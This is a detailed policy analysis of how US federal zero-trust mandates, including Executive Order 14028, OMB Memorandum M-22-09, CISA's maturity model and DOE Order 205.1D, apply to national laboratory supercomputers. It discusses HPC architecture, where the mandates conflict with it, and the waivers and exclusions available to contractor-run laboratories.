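# Federal zero-trust mandates and national laboratory supercomputers

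## What zero trust means and how a laboratory supercomputer is built

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which every access request must pass a policy check, and no request is trusted because of where on the network it comes from. The United States government has required civilian agencies to adopt it since 2022, when the White House budget office issued Memorandum M-22-09. These agencies include the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories run some of the world's fastest supercomputers. The Department of Defense also runs supercomputers and has its own zero-trust programme.

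A supercomputer, or high-performance computing (HPC) system, consists of many computers that share a fast network and file storage and run as one machine for large calculations. Engineers have usually controlled access from outside closely but left the inside fairly open. Zero trust rests on the assumption that an intruder may already be inside.

### Perimeters and policy checks

Office networks long worked on a similar plan. A firewall, which filters traffic between the internal network and the internet, kept strangers out, and a user who had logged in could reach many machines. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) explain in *Zero Trust Architecture*, the basic guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that an attacker who gets past the perimeter can move unhindered from machine to machine. They count this "lateral movement" among the biggest challenges for federal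 agencies. The perimeter has also become hard to locate now that staff work remotely and agencies use commercial clouds.

The idea of zero trust predates the name. The Defense Department published a design called "black core", which moved protection from the network's perimeter to individual transactions, and in 2004 the Jericho Forum publicised the case against relying on one static defence around a large network. John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" while at the research firm Forrester.

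In the NIST design, a policy decision point decides whether to allow each request. Its policy engine grants, denies or revokes access, and its policy administrator carries out the decision by opening or closing the connection. A policy enforcement point sits in the path of the traffic and lets through only what the administrator has approved. For example, when an employee tries to open the personnel database from an office laptop, software on the laptop forwards the request. The engine checks who is asking, whether the laptop has its security updates, and perhaps the time of day or signs of odd behaviour. If the engine grants access, the administrator sets up an encrypted channel between the laptop and a gateway in front of the database, and closes it when the work ends or the session times out.

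Behind the enforcement point the checking stops. Rose and colleagues call the space beyond it an "implicit trust zone" and compare it to an airport, where passengers who have cleared security mill about the boarding area and everyone there counts as trusted. Since a checkpoint cannot apply policy to what happens behind it, they want each zone to be as small as possible. Their seven tenets, in plain words, are these:

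1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource.
2. All communication needs protection, wherever it takes place. A request from inside the organisation's own network must meet the same requirements as one from outside.
3. Access comes one session at a time, with the fewest privileges the task needs, and permission to use one resource does not carry over to another.
4. Policy is dynamic. It takes account of the user's identity and the state of the application and device, and it may also weigh behaviour and circumstances.
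5. The organisation monitors the security of all the devices it owns or admits, and trusts none of them inherently.
6. Users and devices prove their identity and permissions before they get access, and may have to do so again during a session.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about devices, traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve security.

Rose and colleagues present the tenets as an ideal and say an organisation may not fully achieve all of them. They expect most organisations to combine zero trust with perimeter defence. They also describe an "enclave" variant, in which one gateway sits at the boundary of a whole data centre because the machines inside cannot each have their own. The drawback is that the gateway may not be able to protect each resource individually.

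### The path of a job

University researchers can have accounts on Frontier, a supercomputer that the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) operates at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Frontier has 9,408 compute nodes, the computers that run submitted jobs, according to the OLCF slides *HPCC Crash Course* (2026).

Login is the most closely guarded step. OLCF's *Connecting* explains that the researcher needs a security token, which staff activate only after verifying the researcher's identity from a notarised form or in an online appointment. The researcher then connects over Secure Shell (SSH), a protocol that encrypts the whole session, and types a PIN followed by a six-digit code from the token. The code changes every 30 seconds and works only once. OLCF also refuses connections that try to reuse an earlier one.

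The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in Berkeley, California, is more lenient on that last point. Users of its Perlmutter machine enter a password and a one-time code, or generate a temporary key that lets them connect without logging in again for up to 24 hours, according to NERSC's *Establishing Connections*. These checks concern the person. According to NERSC training slides (2024), a user needs an internet connection, a computer with a terminal, a username, a password and a second factor. The list doesn't specify who must own the computer or whether it must have its security updates.

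The researcher logs in to a login node, a shared computer for preparing work and submitting jobs. The operating system checks file permissions there, much as it would on an office server. In *HPC with Enhanced User Separation*, an account of practice at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Prout, Reuther and colleagues (2024) note that users can see one another's running processes by default. They add that "every HPC user is a software developer", though seldom by profession, and that some of the code users run is a first draft with no security built in.

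An account alone does not entitle a researcher to computing time; NERSC, for example, requires each account to belong to an allocation. To run a program, the researcher writes a short script and submits it to the scheduler, the software that queues jobs and assigns them to compute nodes. The scheduler then acts on the researcher's behalf, so they need not be present. In *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture*, the NIST guide that divides a supercomputer into four zones, Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) warn that processes like the scheduler have high privileges, which an attacker could exploit by compromising one. The scheduler is protected in part because only computers inside the system can reach it.

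Compute nodes are further from the outside world. According to ALCF's *Connect and login*, users at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago cannot reach these nodes directly and can run code there only through the scheduler. By default, though, schedulers let jobs from several users share a node. Guo and colleagues write that file permissions and the operating system's controls are often all that separates one user from another. In some configurations, an intruder who gains "root", the administrator account with unrestricted access, on one compute node in effect has it on every system in the machine. A smaller risk is that graphics processors keep data in memory between jobs unless the site arranges to clear it.

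A large job runs as thousands of processes that exchange data over the interconnect, the fast internal network. Most such jobs use the Message Passing Interface (MPI), a standard for sending data between the parts of a program. Prout and colleagues point out that MPI software neither encrypts the data nor verifies the identity of the process at the other end. Nodes can also read and write each other's memory directly, bypassing the kernel (the core of the operating system) and its protections. According to *MIT SuperCloud Portal Workspace* (2017), supercomputer operators traditionally gave users unrestricted use of the internal network and left each application to do its own authentication.

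The job reads its input from a parallel file system and writes its results there. The system spreads files over many servers so that many nodes can use them at once. Frontier's file system, Orion, holds 679 petabytes. Each node's operating system decides whether a user may open a file, and the storage servers generally accept that decision. As a result, Guo and colleagues write, a rogue computer that attached itself to the file system would have complete control of all the data on it. NERSC attaches its main file systems to almost all its computers, so storage also links those machines to each other. By default, every member of a project there can read and write in the project's shared directory.

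Finally, the researcher copies the results out through a data transfer node, a server dedicated to moving files. These nodes often sit in a Science DMZ, a network arrangement that lets very large data flows bypass ordinary firewalls, which would slow them down. The user still has to log in, and file permissions still apply. At NERSC, the transfer nodes have direct access to most of the file systems, so they provide a second way to reach the same data.

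### Why the interior is open

Speed is the main reason. Prout and colleagues point out that nobody notices when a web page takes a few milliseconds longer to load, but the same delay in a memory transfer between nodes can significantly slow an MPI job. The parts of such a job depend closely on each other. In a weather simulation, each node might hold one patch of the map, and it cannot compute the next moment until it has its neighbours' results for the last one. A delay at any node soon holds up the others, and it recurs at every step. If a security check added one millisecond to each of a million steps, the job would take about 17 minutes longer, or some 2,600 node-hours if it ran on all of Frontier's nodes.

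Prout and colleagues report that the patches for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws, slowed systems by 15 to 40 percent. But they also say that many security measures don't reduce performance at all. So although speed is a good reason to leave the interconnect unencrypted, it hardly justifies letting users see each other's processes.

Long unattended runs are another difficulty, because a queued job may start in the middle of the night, when nobody is there to type a code. The job has to keep running under the researcher's authority without further input, and a failed check halfway through could lose hours of work on thousands of nodes. Shared storage is also hard to police, because a parallel file system may move terabytes each second for many jobs at once, and checking policy on every read would slow them all. Guo and colleagues observe that most sites devote their resources to performance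 rather than security tools, and that commercial tools are mostly made for stand-alone machines such as laptops.

A supercomputer's interior need not be open. Alam, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC*, agree that supercomputers typically rely on a trusted network domain to run at close to bare-hardware speed. But they used the seven zero-trust tenets to design Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer in Bristol, where users and administrators need short-lived, role-based tokens to move between zones. However, they designed it from scratch, and most of their checks control entry to a zone rather than traffic between nodes during a job.

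Attackers do target supercomputers. In May 2020 intruders broke into several European centres, and machines in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom went offline for hours or perhaps days, which disrupted research on COVID-19.

### Open-science and classified machines

Frontier is an open-science machine. OLCF describes its centre as a facility for unclassified computing, free to researchers who publish their results. Many of its users work for other institutions, which limits what the laboratory can demand of them. Rose and colleagues accept that an organisation generally cannot impose its internal policies on outsiders, but may be able to apply some of them to people with whom it has a special relationship. A user with an account seems to fit that description. The centre also handles some sensitive material, and OLCF keeps a separate login node, Citadel, for what it calls its moderate-enhanced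 enclave.

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, does classified work. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) ranked it second in the world in June, at 1.809 exaflops, or 1.809 quintillion calculations a second, and TOP500 (2026) reported no change in the top ten in November. Its users are scientists from the three nuclear weapons laboratories, who maintain the ageing stockpile and work on new warheads (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2024). Planned uses include AI assistants that the laboratories train on classified data. Nextgov/FCW's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* (2026) describes a newer cluster that will take some of the classified work.

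Classified and unclassified supercomputers differ in their data, their users and the law that applies to them, but not necessarily in their hardware. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Scaling El Capitan* (2025) notes that El Capitan has an unclassified sibling, Tuolumne, which the laboratory set aside for open science. A classified computer is a national security system, and NIST's guidelines apply to such systems only if the officials in charge of them expressly approve. The seven tenets can therefore apply to El Capitan only with that approval or through the separate rules for national security systems.

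### Where the two pictures conflict

Much turns on what counts as a resource. If Frontier as a whole is one resource, its login and transfer nodes can pass for the gateways of an enclave, which the NIST guide allows. If every compute node, file system and service is a resource, as the first tenet suggests, then nearly everything past the login node is one very large boarding area. The conflicts over particular requirements are easier to state:

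- Users of the open-science centres log in with typed one-time codes, which a fake site can capture and reuse. The 2022 mandate calls for logins that resist this.
- Zero trust takes the state of the user's device into account. Open-science centres admit people whose computers belong to someone else.
- Permission for one resource should not carry over to another, yet one login gives access to the scheduler, the compute nodes and the shared storage.
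- All communication should have protection, and MPI traffic between compute nodes usually has none.
- The organisation should watch its devices and traffic closely. Direct transfers between nodes bypass the kernel, and Guo and colleagues warn that their speed and novelty make suspicious activity hard to spot.
- Trust should be open to review for as long as a session lasts, but a job may run for hours on the strength of a login that ended before it began.

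## What the federal civilian mandate requires

The civilian mandate consists of an executive order and a memorandum that turns the order into tasks. President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 in May 2021, a few months after agencies responded to serious compromises of two widely used products, SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), gave each agency head 60 days to write a plan and schedule for a zero-trust architecture. Agencies also had 180 days to adopt multi-factor authentication (MFA), which combines at least two kinds of proof of identity, and to encrypt data in storage and in transit. Civilian agencies that could not meet the 180-day deadline had to explain why to the White House in writing.

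The order left the contents of the plans largely open. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) filled them in, first in a draft for public comment in September 2021 and then in Memorandum M-22-09 of 26 January 2022. Agencies had 30 days to name a lead official, 60 days to submit a plan and budget, and until the end of fiscal year 2024, on 30 September 2024, to reach the memorandum's goals. OMB's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022), the web edition of the memorandum, sorts the goals into five areas:

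- Identity: staff use accounts that the agency manages centrally, and they log in by methods that resist phishing.
- Devices: the government has a complete inventory of the devices it operates or authorises, and can detect and respond to attacks on them.
- Networks: agencies encrypt web traffic and address look-ups, and begin to break their perimeters into isolated environments.
- Applications: agencies treat every application as if it were on the internet, test it rigorously and welcome outsiders' reports of flaws.
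- Data: agencies categorise their data, monitor access to sensitive data in commercial clouds and keep agency-wide logs.

The binding part of the memorandum is an appendix, OMB's *Task Matrix*, which lists 19 tasks: one general, five on identity, three on devices, four on networks, five on applications and one on data. Seventeen use the word "must". Of the two that use "should", one concerns checks on the user's device and the other concerns "immutable workloads", meaning software that staff replace whole instead of altering in place. Ten tasks have no date of their own. Agencies only had to include them in their plans, so only the general deadline of 2024 applies to them.

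The body of the memorandum contains requirements beyond the 19 tasks, such as a dedicated programme for testing applications. It is inconsistent about whether agencies have to check a user's device. Under a summary list, agencies "must consider at least one device-level signal" when they authorise a user, such as whether the laptop has its security updates. In the fuller explanation and the task list, they "should work to incorporate" one. An open-science centre that knows nothing about its users' laptops would break a rule under the first wording but only fall short of a recommendation under the second. The softer wording is probably the better guide, because it appears in the more detailed passages.

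The OMB memorandum does not mention supercomputers or research computing. It mentions scientific research once, in a list of what agencies do. Its examples (email, web applications, shared documents) come from office work. Anyone applying the text to a machine like Frontier therefore has to argue by analogy.

### Who must use a phishing-resistant login

The mandate's login requirements affect supercomputers most. Agencies must require "a phishing-resistant method to access agency-hosted accounts". For routine access by staff, contractors and partners, agency systems "must discontinue support for authentication methods that fail to ...", which OMB says include one-time codes. Acceptable methods include PIV, the federal smart card, and Web Authentication, an open standard that works with security keys. Read literally, the rule excludes the typed codes that Oak Ridge and NERSC ask for, if it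 covers their users.

The mandate's requirements for people outside an agency depend on whether they count as partners. A footnote describes partners as outsiders whose use of the agency's systems calls for strong multi-factor authentication (MFA). It gives contractors submitting financial information as an example and lets each agency decide who else qualifies. The requirement is lighter for the general public, who may decline the phishing-resistant login that public-facing systems supporting MFA had to offer within a year.

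A university physicist with time on Frontier is not clearly a "partner" or a member of the public. The physicist does not work for the government but has an account that the centre has vetted. "Partner" seems to fit better, because the centre already requires MFA, which is close to the footnote's test. If the Department of Energy instead treated such users as members of the public, the centre would have to offer security keys but could keep accepting typed codes.

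A later OMB memorandum, *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (Vought, 2026), doesn't settle the matter. It defines public-facing sites as those meant for members of the public rather than for federal employees or contractors acting for an agency, but this definition applies only within the memorandum. Agencies remain responsible for the logins of their own workforce. The memorandum also exempts services used solely by organisations or by people acting on their behalf, and a researcher who represents a university might be such a person.

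OMB changed its rules on weaker logins after the public comments. The draft, *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2021), allowed them only as exceptions that the chief information officer had to approve and that had to be monitored and periodically reconsidered. The final version drops that sentence and keeps only "exceptional procedures" for emergencies and account recovery. As written, this gives a laboratory less room to keep one-time codes for everyday use, but it also removes an approval step that would have left a record of who was keeping them.

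Two other changes from the draft suit supercomputers better. The final text adds that agency identity systems should support people who log in through "scripts and command line tools", as most supercomputer users do. Under the draft, any agency component with its own identity system was to consolidate around a single one that could exchange identities with the rest of the agency. The final version says agencies should reduce their login systems to as few "as practicable", which is an easier standard for a department whose computing centres issue their own accounts.

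The memorandum has no special provision for jobs that outlast a user's login session. It states that every request for access "should be evaluated" and that agencies should be able to reassess a session in progress. Because both statements use "should", neither creates a firm duty to recheck a researcher's authority when a queued job starts.

### Inventories and endpoint agents

Agencies must create "ongoing, reliable, and complete asset inventories", partly through Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM), a Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) programme that helps agencies monitor what is on their networks. This should be one of the easier duties for the supercomputer itself, because the operator bought the nodes together and manages them as a set. The goal covers devices that the government operates or "authorizes for Government use", but it is unclear whether accepting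 a login from a physicist's own laptop amounts to authorising the laptop.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed CDM in 2025. Officials from 21 of 23 agencies told GAO that they had not fully implemented the programme's network security and data protection functions. Several agencies blamed a lack of guidance.

Agencies must ensure that their endpoint agents, which the government calls endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools, meet CISA's technical requirements and "are deployed and operated across their agency". OMB concedes that compatible tools may not exist for some specialised systems, such as mainframes, but adds that these systems are still at risk and may need other zero-trust defences. This is the closest the memorandum comes to discussing supercomputers, and it does not exempt specialised systems from the rule.

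The analogy with mainframes holds only in part. Guo and colleagues' observation that vendors make most security tools for stand-alone machines supports it. But a centre's usual objection to putting an agent on every compute node is that it would slow the calculations. An agent that runs but slows them too much is still a compatible tool, and OMB makes no exception for lost speed.

OMB's draft would have required an agent on every "human-operated" device that an agency issued. Nobody sits at a compute node, so a laboratory could have argued that the requirement covered only staff workstations and perhaps the login nodes. OMB then deleted "human-operated", which extended the requirement to compute nodes, and the remark about mainframes only partly reverses that change.

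### Encrypted traffic and isolated environments

The encryption tasks cover two protocols, DNS and HTTP. The Domain Name System (DNS) converts a name such as whitehouse.gov into a numerical address, and agencies must use encrypted DNS "wherever it is technically supported". HTTP is the protocol of the web, and many programs also use it to exchange data with each other. HTTPS is its encrypted form, and agencies must "enforce authenticated HTTPS for all production HTTP traffic", even when the traffic never leaves their own network. Earlier policy had required encryption only for web services reachable from the internet.

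On a supercomputer, the web rule applies to any portal where users check their jobs and to any service that accepts jobs over HTTP, including those on the internal network. It doesn't apply to MPI messages or to the traffic between compute nodes and the parallel file system, because neither uses HTTP.

A broader sentence in OMB's memorandum does cover MPI traffic: "All traffic must be encrypted and authenticated as soon as practicable." OMB attached no task or date to it and told agencies to concentrate on DNS and HTTP in the near term. A centre that leaves MPI traffic unencrypted therefore violates none of the 19 tasks, but it has to rely on the word "practicable" to comply with the general rule. The executive order required encryption of data in transit within 180 days, to the maximum extent consistent with the law, and made no exception for systems that encryption would slow down. The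 written explanation required by the order was one place to argue that encryption was not practicable, at least for the department as a whole.

Each agency must write a plan to "isolate its applications and environments", and must move away from any broad internal network that gives access to many unrelated systems. The draft was stricter here too, because OMB wanted agencies to move towards a state in which "every distinct application they run is in its own separate network environment". On a supercomputer where researchers run their own programs, that could have meant a separate network for every job.

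The final text lets agencies choose or combine three NIST approaches: tighter identity-based control, small segments around individual resources, and separation by network. The purpose is to ensure that an intruder who takes over one application or component "cannot easily move laterally" to others. A laboratory could plausibly treat the whole supercomputer as one environment and isolate it from payroll and email. But the quoted sentence also mentions components, and an intruder with administrator rights on one compute node can, in some configurations, control the rest. Isolating only the machine as a whole would not prevent that.

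### Applications on the internet, and data

Agencies had a year to choose "at least one FISMA Moderate system" that required a login and was not reachable from the internet, and to allow its "full-featured operation over the internet" without a virtual private network or similar tunnel. ("Moderate" is a rating under federal security law, explained below.) The Department of Energy could comply without changing a supercomputer, since one system per agency is enough. Users of the open-science machines already log in over the internet, so the centres were ahead of many offices on this point.

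A related rule, that agencies must enforce MFA "at the application layer, instead of the network layer", is harder to apply to supercomputers. OMB was targeting private networks that give a user access to everything after one check. A login node resembles an application because researchers work there, but it also gives access to the rest of the machine. Whether MFA at the login node alone satisfies the rule depends on whether the scheduler and the storage count as separate applications.

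The testing requirements raise a similar difficulty. Before an agency authorises a system, it must test it with both automated tools and manual expert analysis. It must also welcome outside reports of vulnerabilities in its internet-accessible systems. These requirements are feasible for a centre's login service or web portal, but would be unworkable for the programs that researchers write and change from week to week. OMB does not explain whether such code is part of the agency's system.

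The only data task in the memorandum's list required agencies to draw up initial categories of sensitive electronic documents within 120 days, so they could monitor and perhaps restrict how staff share them. The memorandum's example is a template for procurement papers. The body also requires agencies to audit access to encrypted data in commercial clouds. In the draft, OMB explicitly exempted data that agencies encrypt on their own premises, and the final wording also covers only the cloud, so the audit requirement does not apply to the hundreds of petabytes in a laboratory's own file system.

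### The CISA maturity model

M-22-09 sets a minimum, and agencies measure progress beyond it with CISA's *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023), now in version 2.0. The model's five pillars are the areas listed above, which OMB took from the 2021 version. Three capabilities apply to all five pillars: visibility and analytics (seeing and interpreting what happens on a system), automation and orchestration (using software to carry out security responses), and governance (setting and enforcing policy).

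Each pillar contains several functions, and for each function the model describes four stages:

- Traditional: staff configure access and security by hand, under fixed rules.
- Initial: some automation begins, and permissions start to change after the account is set up.
- Advanced: automated controls operate wherever applicable and work together across pillars, and access depends on assessments of risk.
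- Optimal: access is fully automated, lasts only as long as needed and adjusts continuously to what the system observes.

CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model is guidance, which CISA calls "one of many paths" and "a general guide", and warns against reading as a strict set of requirements. It does not cover problems specific to industrial control equipment and some connected devices. Supercomputers do not appear in its introduction or in any of the five pillars, but its definition of a device includes any server that can connect to a network, which covers every compute node.

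CISA designed the model mainly for an agency as a whole, but agencies score individual systems too. OMB guidance directs them to record the maturity of every high-impact system and "high-value asset". *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that 13 of 22 agencies had done this fully, six partly and three not at all.

One machine can score very differently on different pillars. An open-science supercomputer might, for example, have all its users log in with security keys. Each login gives access to a single project and expires with the session, and software scans some of the account logs for odd behaviour. All the nodes share one fast network, MPI messages travel unencrypted, and the security team watches only traffic that crosses the boundary. Under CISA's descriptions, this machine would score roughly as follows.

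| Pillar | Function | The imagined machine | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Authentication | Security keys for all users, checked at login | Advanced |
| Identity | Access management | Access to one project for one session | Advanced |
| Identity | Visibility and analytics | Automated analysis of some account logs | Advanced |
| Networks | Segmentation | One internal network with few restrictions | Traditional |
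| Networks | Traffic encryption | Encrypted logins, unencrypted MPI | Traditional |
| Networks | Visibility and analytics | Limited monitoring at the boundary | Traditional |

The machine would struggle to reach the Optimal stage for authentication, which requires the agency to keep validating identity after granting access, because its jobs run unattended. Its low rating for encryption is open to dispute, because the Advanced stage requires an agency to encrypt "all applicable" traffic protocols and CISA does not define "applicable". An assessor who decided that MPI was not applicable could raise the encryption rating by two stages without any change to the machine.

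CISA expects pillars to progress at different speeds, so an uneven profile is not in itself a sign of failure. But a single average would be misleading, because this machine is hard to enter with a stolen password and easy to move around in afterwards.

### The law underneath

The mandate adds to older law. According to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires agencies to protect the information and systems that support their operations. An agency first rates the harm that would follow from each of three events: a system's data leaking, someone altering the data, or the system ceasing to work. The rating is low for limited harm, moderate for serious harm, and high for severe or catastrophic harm. The highest of the three ratings sets the impact level of the whole system. A supercomputer that held only publishable data might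 rate low for leaks but still count as moderate overall, because tampering with its results could do serious harm.

The impact level determines the baseline, the default set of security controls from the NIST catalogue SP 800-53. For example, control AC-6, which limits users to the privileges their work requires, is in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one. The agency adapts the baseline to the system, tests the controls and submits the results to an authorizing official. This federal employee accepts the remaining risk and allows the system to run.

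M-22-09 did not replace this procedure, although the two are slightly at odds. An authorisation covers everything inside a boundary drawn around a system, while CISA encourages agencies to focus less on such boundaries and to protect each application as if it faced the outside world. At the national laboratories, the Energy Department also passes security requirements to its contractors through its own Order 205.1D.

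National security systems follow separate rules. SecurityWeek lists their exemption among the main parts of Executive Order 14028, and a footnote in CISA's model points to National Security Memorandum 8, which covers national security, defence and intelligence systems. El Capitan's classified work therefore falls outside M-22-09. The Defense Department has its own Zero Trust Reference Architecture, from which OMB borrowed a definition of zero trust.

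### The mandate in late 2026

M-22-09 still appears to be in force, more than two years after its deadline. In June 2025, President Trump amended the executive order behind it through Executive Order 14306 but left the zero-trust provisions in place, according to *Executive Order 14028 Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity*, a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to the government. The summary also describes M-22-09 and version 2.0 of the CISA model as current guidance. CISA was still adding to its zero-trust series in June 2026, as Jamison (2026) reported in *CISA Issues Zero Trust Guide Supporting TIC 3.0 Adoption*.

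OMB has withdrawn several related memorandums. M-26-05, issued in 2026, rescinded two that had required software vendors to attest to their security practices, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). The data section of M-22-09 still relies for logging on M-21-31, which OMB has rescinded and replaced with M-26-14, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Shifting from Data Hoarding to Active Defense* (2026). CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* quotes at least one analyst who fears the replacement could do harm.

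GAO continues to audit agencies against the zero-trust guidance, and in November 2026 it published a review of 22 civilian agencies' plans. Twenty had fully developed plans, but only five had addressed all the OMB and NIST guidance that GAO selected. The audit assessed plans and did not test whether the defences work, so the headline of Bracken's article, that five agencies have "fully adopted" zero trust, overstates its findings. The Department of Energy was among the 17 agencies that fell short. GAO made one recommendation to the department, that it fully identify the "actors" in its computing environment, a term NIST uses for both people and automated accounts.

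## How the mandate binds a contractor-run laboratory, and the ways out of it

OMB's memorandum gives instructions to federal agencies, but the people who run the national laboratories are mostly not federal employees. They work for universities and companies that hold management and operating contracts with the Department of Energy. The University of California, for example, runs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), which hosts the NERSC supercomputers. A contractor's duties come from its contract, so a White House rule has to pass through several hands before it binds anyone at NERSC:

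1. OMB issues a memorandum to the department.
2. The department writes the duty into an order of its own. The current one for cybersecurity is Order 205.1D, which the Department of Energy (2024) approved on 30 April.
3. The programme office that oversees the laboratory applies the order through a cybersecurity plan. For Berkeley Lab, Oak Ridge and Argonne this is the Office of Science.
4. An attachment to the order, called the contractor requirements document, lists what contractors must do.
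5. A contracting officer adds that document to the laboratory's contract.
6. An authorizing official decides whether each system may operate.

The order came 27 months after M-22-09 and five months before OMB's deadline of 30 September 2024. According to the contract's list of directives, which the University of California publishes, the order entered Berkeley Lab's contract on 15 April 2025, more than six months after the deadline.

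### What the order adds

Order 205.1D requires each "departmental element", such as the Office of Science, to write a zero-trust implementation plan and update it every year. The plan must be based on a guide from the department's chief information officer. It is part of the element's wider cybersecurity plan, which must cover all of the element's systems.

The order also requires the department's architecture to move towards an end state in which "every distinct application is run inside of its own perimeter", or is its own perimeter, and staff treat each application as if anyone on the internet could reach it. OMB put a similar goal in its 2021 draft but softened it in the final memorandum, so the department's order is closer to the draft on this point.

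The order does not define "application", so, as with "resource" in the NIST tenets, much depends on whether the whole machine counts as one application. If each researcher's program is an application, the end state is very far off. The order sets no date for reaching it, and a duty to "move towards" it is hard to breach while a laboratory is making any progress.

Other parts of the order are more definite. For instance, it repeats M-22-09's ban on one-time codes and calls for endpoint agents on all endpoints. But these clauses are in the body of the order, which is addressed to the department. Contractors' duties are in Attachment 1, which is much shorter.

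### What Attachment 1 requires of a contractor

| Subject | Body of the order | Attachment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-trust plan | Each departmental element writes one and updates it yearly | The contractor establishes and maintains one "in alignment with the DOE enterprise and network" |
| A perimeter for each application | Required as an end state | Not mentioned |
| Phishing-resistant login | Required throughout the department | Not mentioned |
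| Encryption of data | Required if technically feasible | Not mentioned |
| Endpoint agents | Required on all endpoints | Not mentioned |
| Normal network behaviour | Staff establish a baseline for comparison | The contractor does the same |
| Government-wide policy | Elements must observe it | The contractor adopts federal initiatives as the contracting officer directs "where mission appropriate", or where a departmental plan requires them |
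| Permission to operate | A federal authorizing official is responsible | The contractor needs an approved authorisation before operating a system |

A contractor therefore has a direct duty to keep a zero-trust plan, but Attachment 1 does not specify what the plan must achieve or how often the contractor must update it. Stricter requirements can reach the laboratory through the department-wide cybersecurity plan and the programme office's plan, both of which the contractor must follow. Either could impose phishing-resistant login or any other requirement in the body of the order. The contractor must also pass the requirements on to subcontractors to the extent necessary for its own compliance.

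Attachment 1 is less clear about OMB memorandums. One sentence requires contractors to follow all applicable ones, along with executive orders and NIST publications, under the department's separate order on oversight. The next paragraph requires new or changed external policies to go through the programme office or contracting officer, and through the contractor's own assurance process, "before compliance is mandated". M-22-09 was two years old when the department issued the order, which lists it among its references. The department could argue that the memorandum was an existing requirement when the contractor accepted the order. A laboratory could reply that the memorandum never went through the process. The laboratory's reading fits better with the clause that limits federal initiatives to those the contracting officer directs or a plan requires.

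### How the Office of Science handles a new rule

The latest public version of the programme office's plan for the open-science laboratories is the Department of Energy Office of Science's *Cybersecurity Program Plan* (2020). The office wrote it for the previous order, 205.1C, more than a year before M-22-09, and it does not mention zero trust. Both the plan and the new order call for annual reviews, so the office may well have a later, unpublished version. The 2020 plan is still the best public account of whether and how a White House rule becomes a duty at a laboratory.

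When OMB issues a new directive, the authorizing official for each site works with the Office of Science's chief information security officer to decide whether it applies. If it does, they can add it to the contract as it stands, add a version tailored to the Office of Science, or conclude that the contract already covers it. The site official then prepares a risk decision and an estimate of the resources needed.

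The plan sets out a series of questions for that risk decision. Suppose OMB told agencies to restart every server once a week to install security updates. The official would first ask whether the rule applied to the laboratory, then whether the laboratory had already agreed to tolerate the risk, and then whether existing safeguards dealt with it. If the rule doesn't apply, or the risk is already accepted or dealt with, the matter ends with a recorded local decision.

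Otherwise the laboratory must do a mission impact assessment. Scientists and security staff describe the new risk, the possible responses, and the expense, delays and lost experiments each response would cause. For example, a weekly restart would do little harm to an office server but would end every running job on a supercomputer. The laboratory might propose restarting the login nodes weekly and the compute nodes only during scheduled maintenance, with closer monitoring in between. The plan's term for such substitutes is compensatory controls. To get them approved, the laboratory must compare them with the original requirement and show the authorizing official that the resulting risk is within the site's tolerance. The official reviews them at least once a year.

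A lack of money can also delay a new rule. The office draws up its implementation plan "once funding resources are identified". If the office cannot pay for a safeguard and the laboratory has no other funds, the laboratory records the gap in a plan of action and milestones, a list of known weaknesses with steps for fixing them. This postpones the duty without cancelling it. The Office of Science had a cybersecurity budget of $82.5 million in fiscal year 2026, and the department requested $89.1 million for 2027, an increase of 8 percent. Zero trust is one purpose of that money, but the office's laboratories also need it for the rest of their security.

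### The exclusion for supercomputers

The 2020 plan exempts from its requirements some specialised, mission-critical scientific equipment, "such as high-performance computers or high-performance networks". The exemption applies if staff are unable to secure the equipment or if its scientific function "does not behave properly in a cybersecurity-constrained environment".

The second condition is broad, because a laboratory could argue that almost any safeguard that noticeably slowed a large calculation interferes with the machine's scientific function. However, a laboratory that uses the exclusion must still carry out a mission impact assessment and have its compensatory controls approved. The official who accepts the risk decides what level of protection is enough, so the requirements are negotiated rather than taken from a fixed list.

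The exclusion probably could not survive unchanged under Order 205.1D, which requires an element's plan to cover all its systems. The Office of Science could keep a similar arrangement by including supercomputers in the plan and then granting them exceptions. Someone would then at least have to identify each requirement a machine did not meet. The public record does not establish whether the office has done this, or whether any laboratory has relied on the exclusion for a particular machine.

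### An order with waivers but no exemptions

The department's Order 205.1D requires every site to have a process for exceptions and exemptions, although the exemptions section near the beginning of the order reads "None". Under that process, an authorizing official can grant a waiver for access to particular resources or sites, or "exemptions from requirements in its entirety".

The two clauses probably cover different things. Departmental orders usually have a section on which organisations can be exempted from the whole order, and how. The Department of Energy's *Records Management Program* (2026), an order revised in the 2026 reforms, sends exemption requests through the department's general directives process. The entry "None" in 205.1D seems to mean that no organisation is exempt from the cybersecurity order, while the waiver clause covers individual security controls within it. But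 the clause is worded loosely enough that an official could excuse a system from an entire requirement, and the order sets no criteria for doing so and no time limit on waivers.

Each site must document its procedure for exceptions and exemptions in its cybersecurity plan, and each departmental element must manage a repository of the exceptions and exemptions. OMB's final memorandum dropped the draft's approval step for weaker logins. The department's order effectively brings back some of the paperwork, for every kind of control, but does not require anyone to publish the repository.

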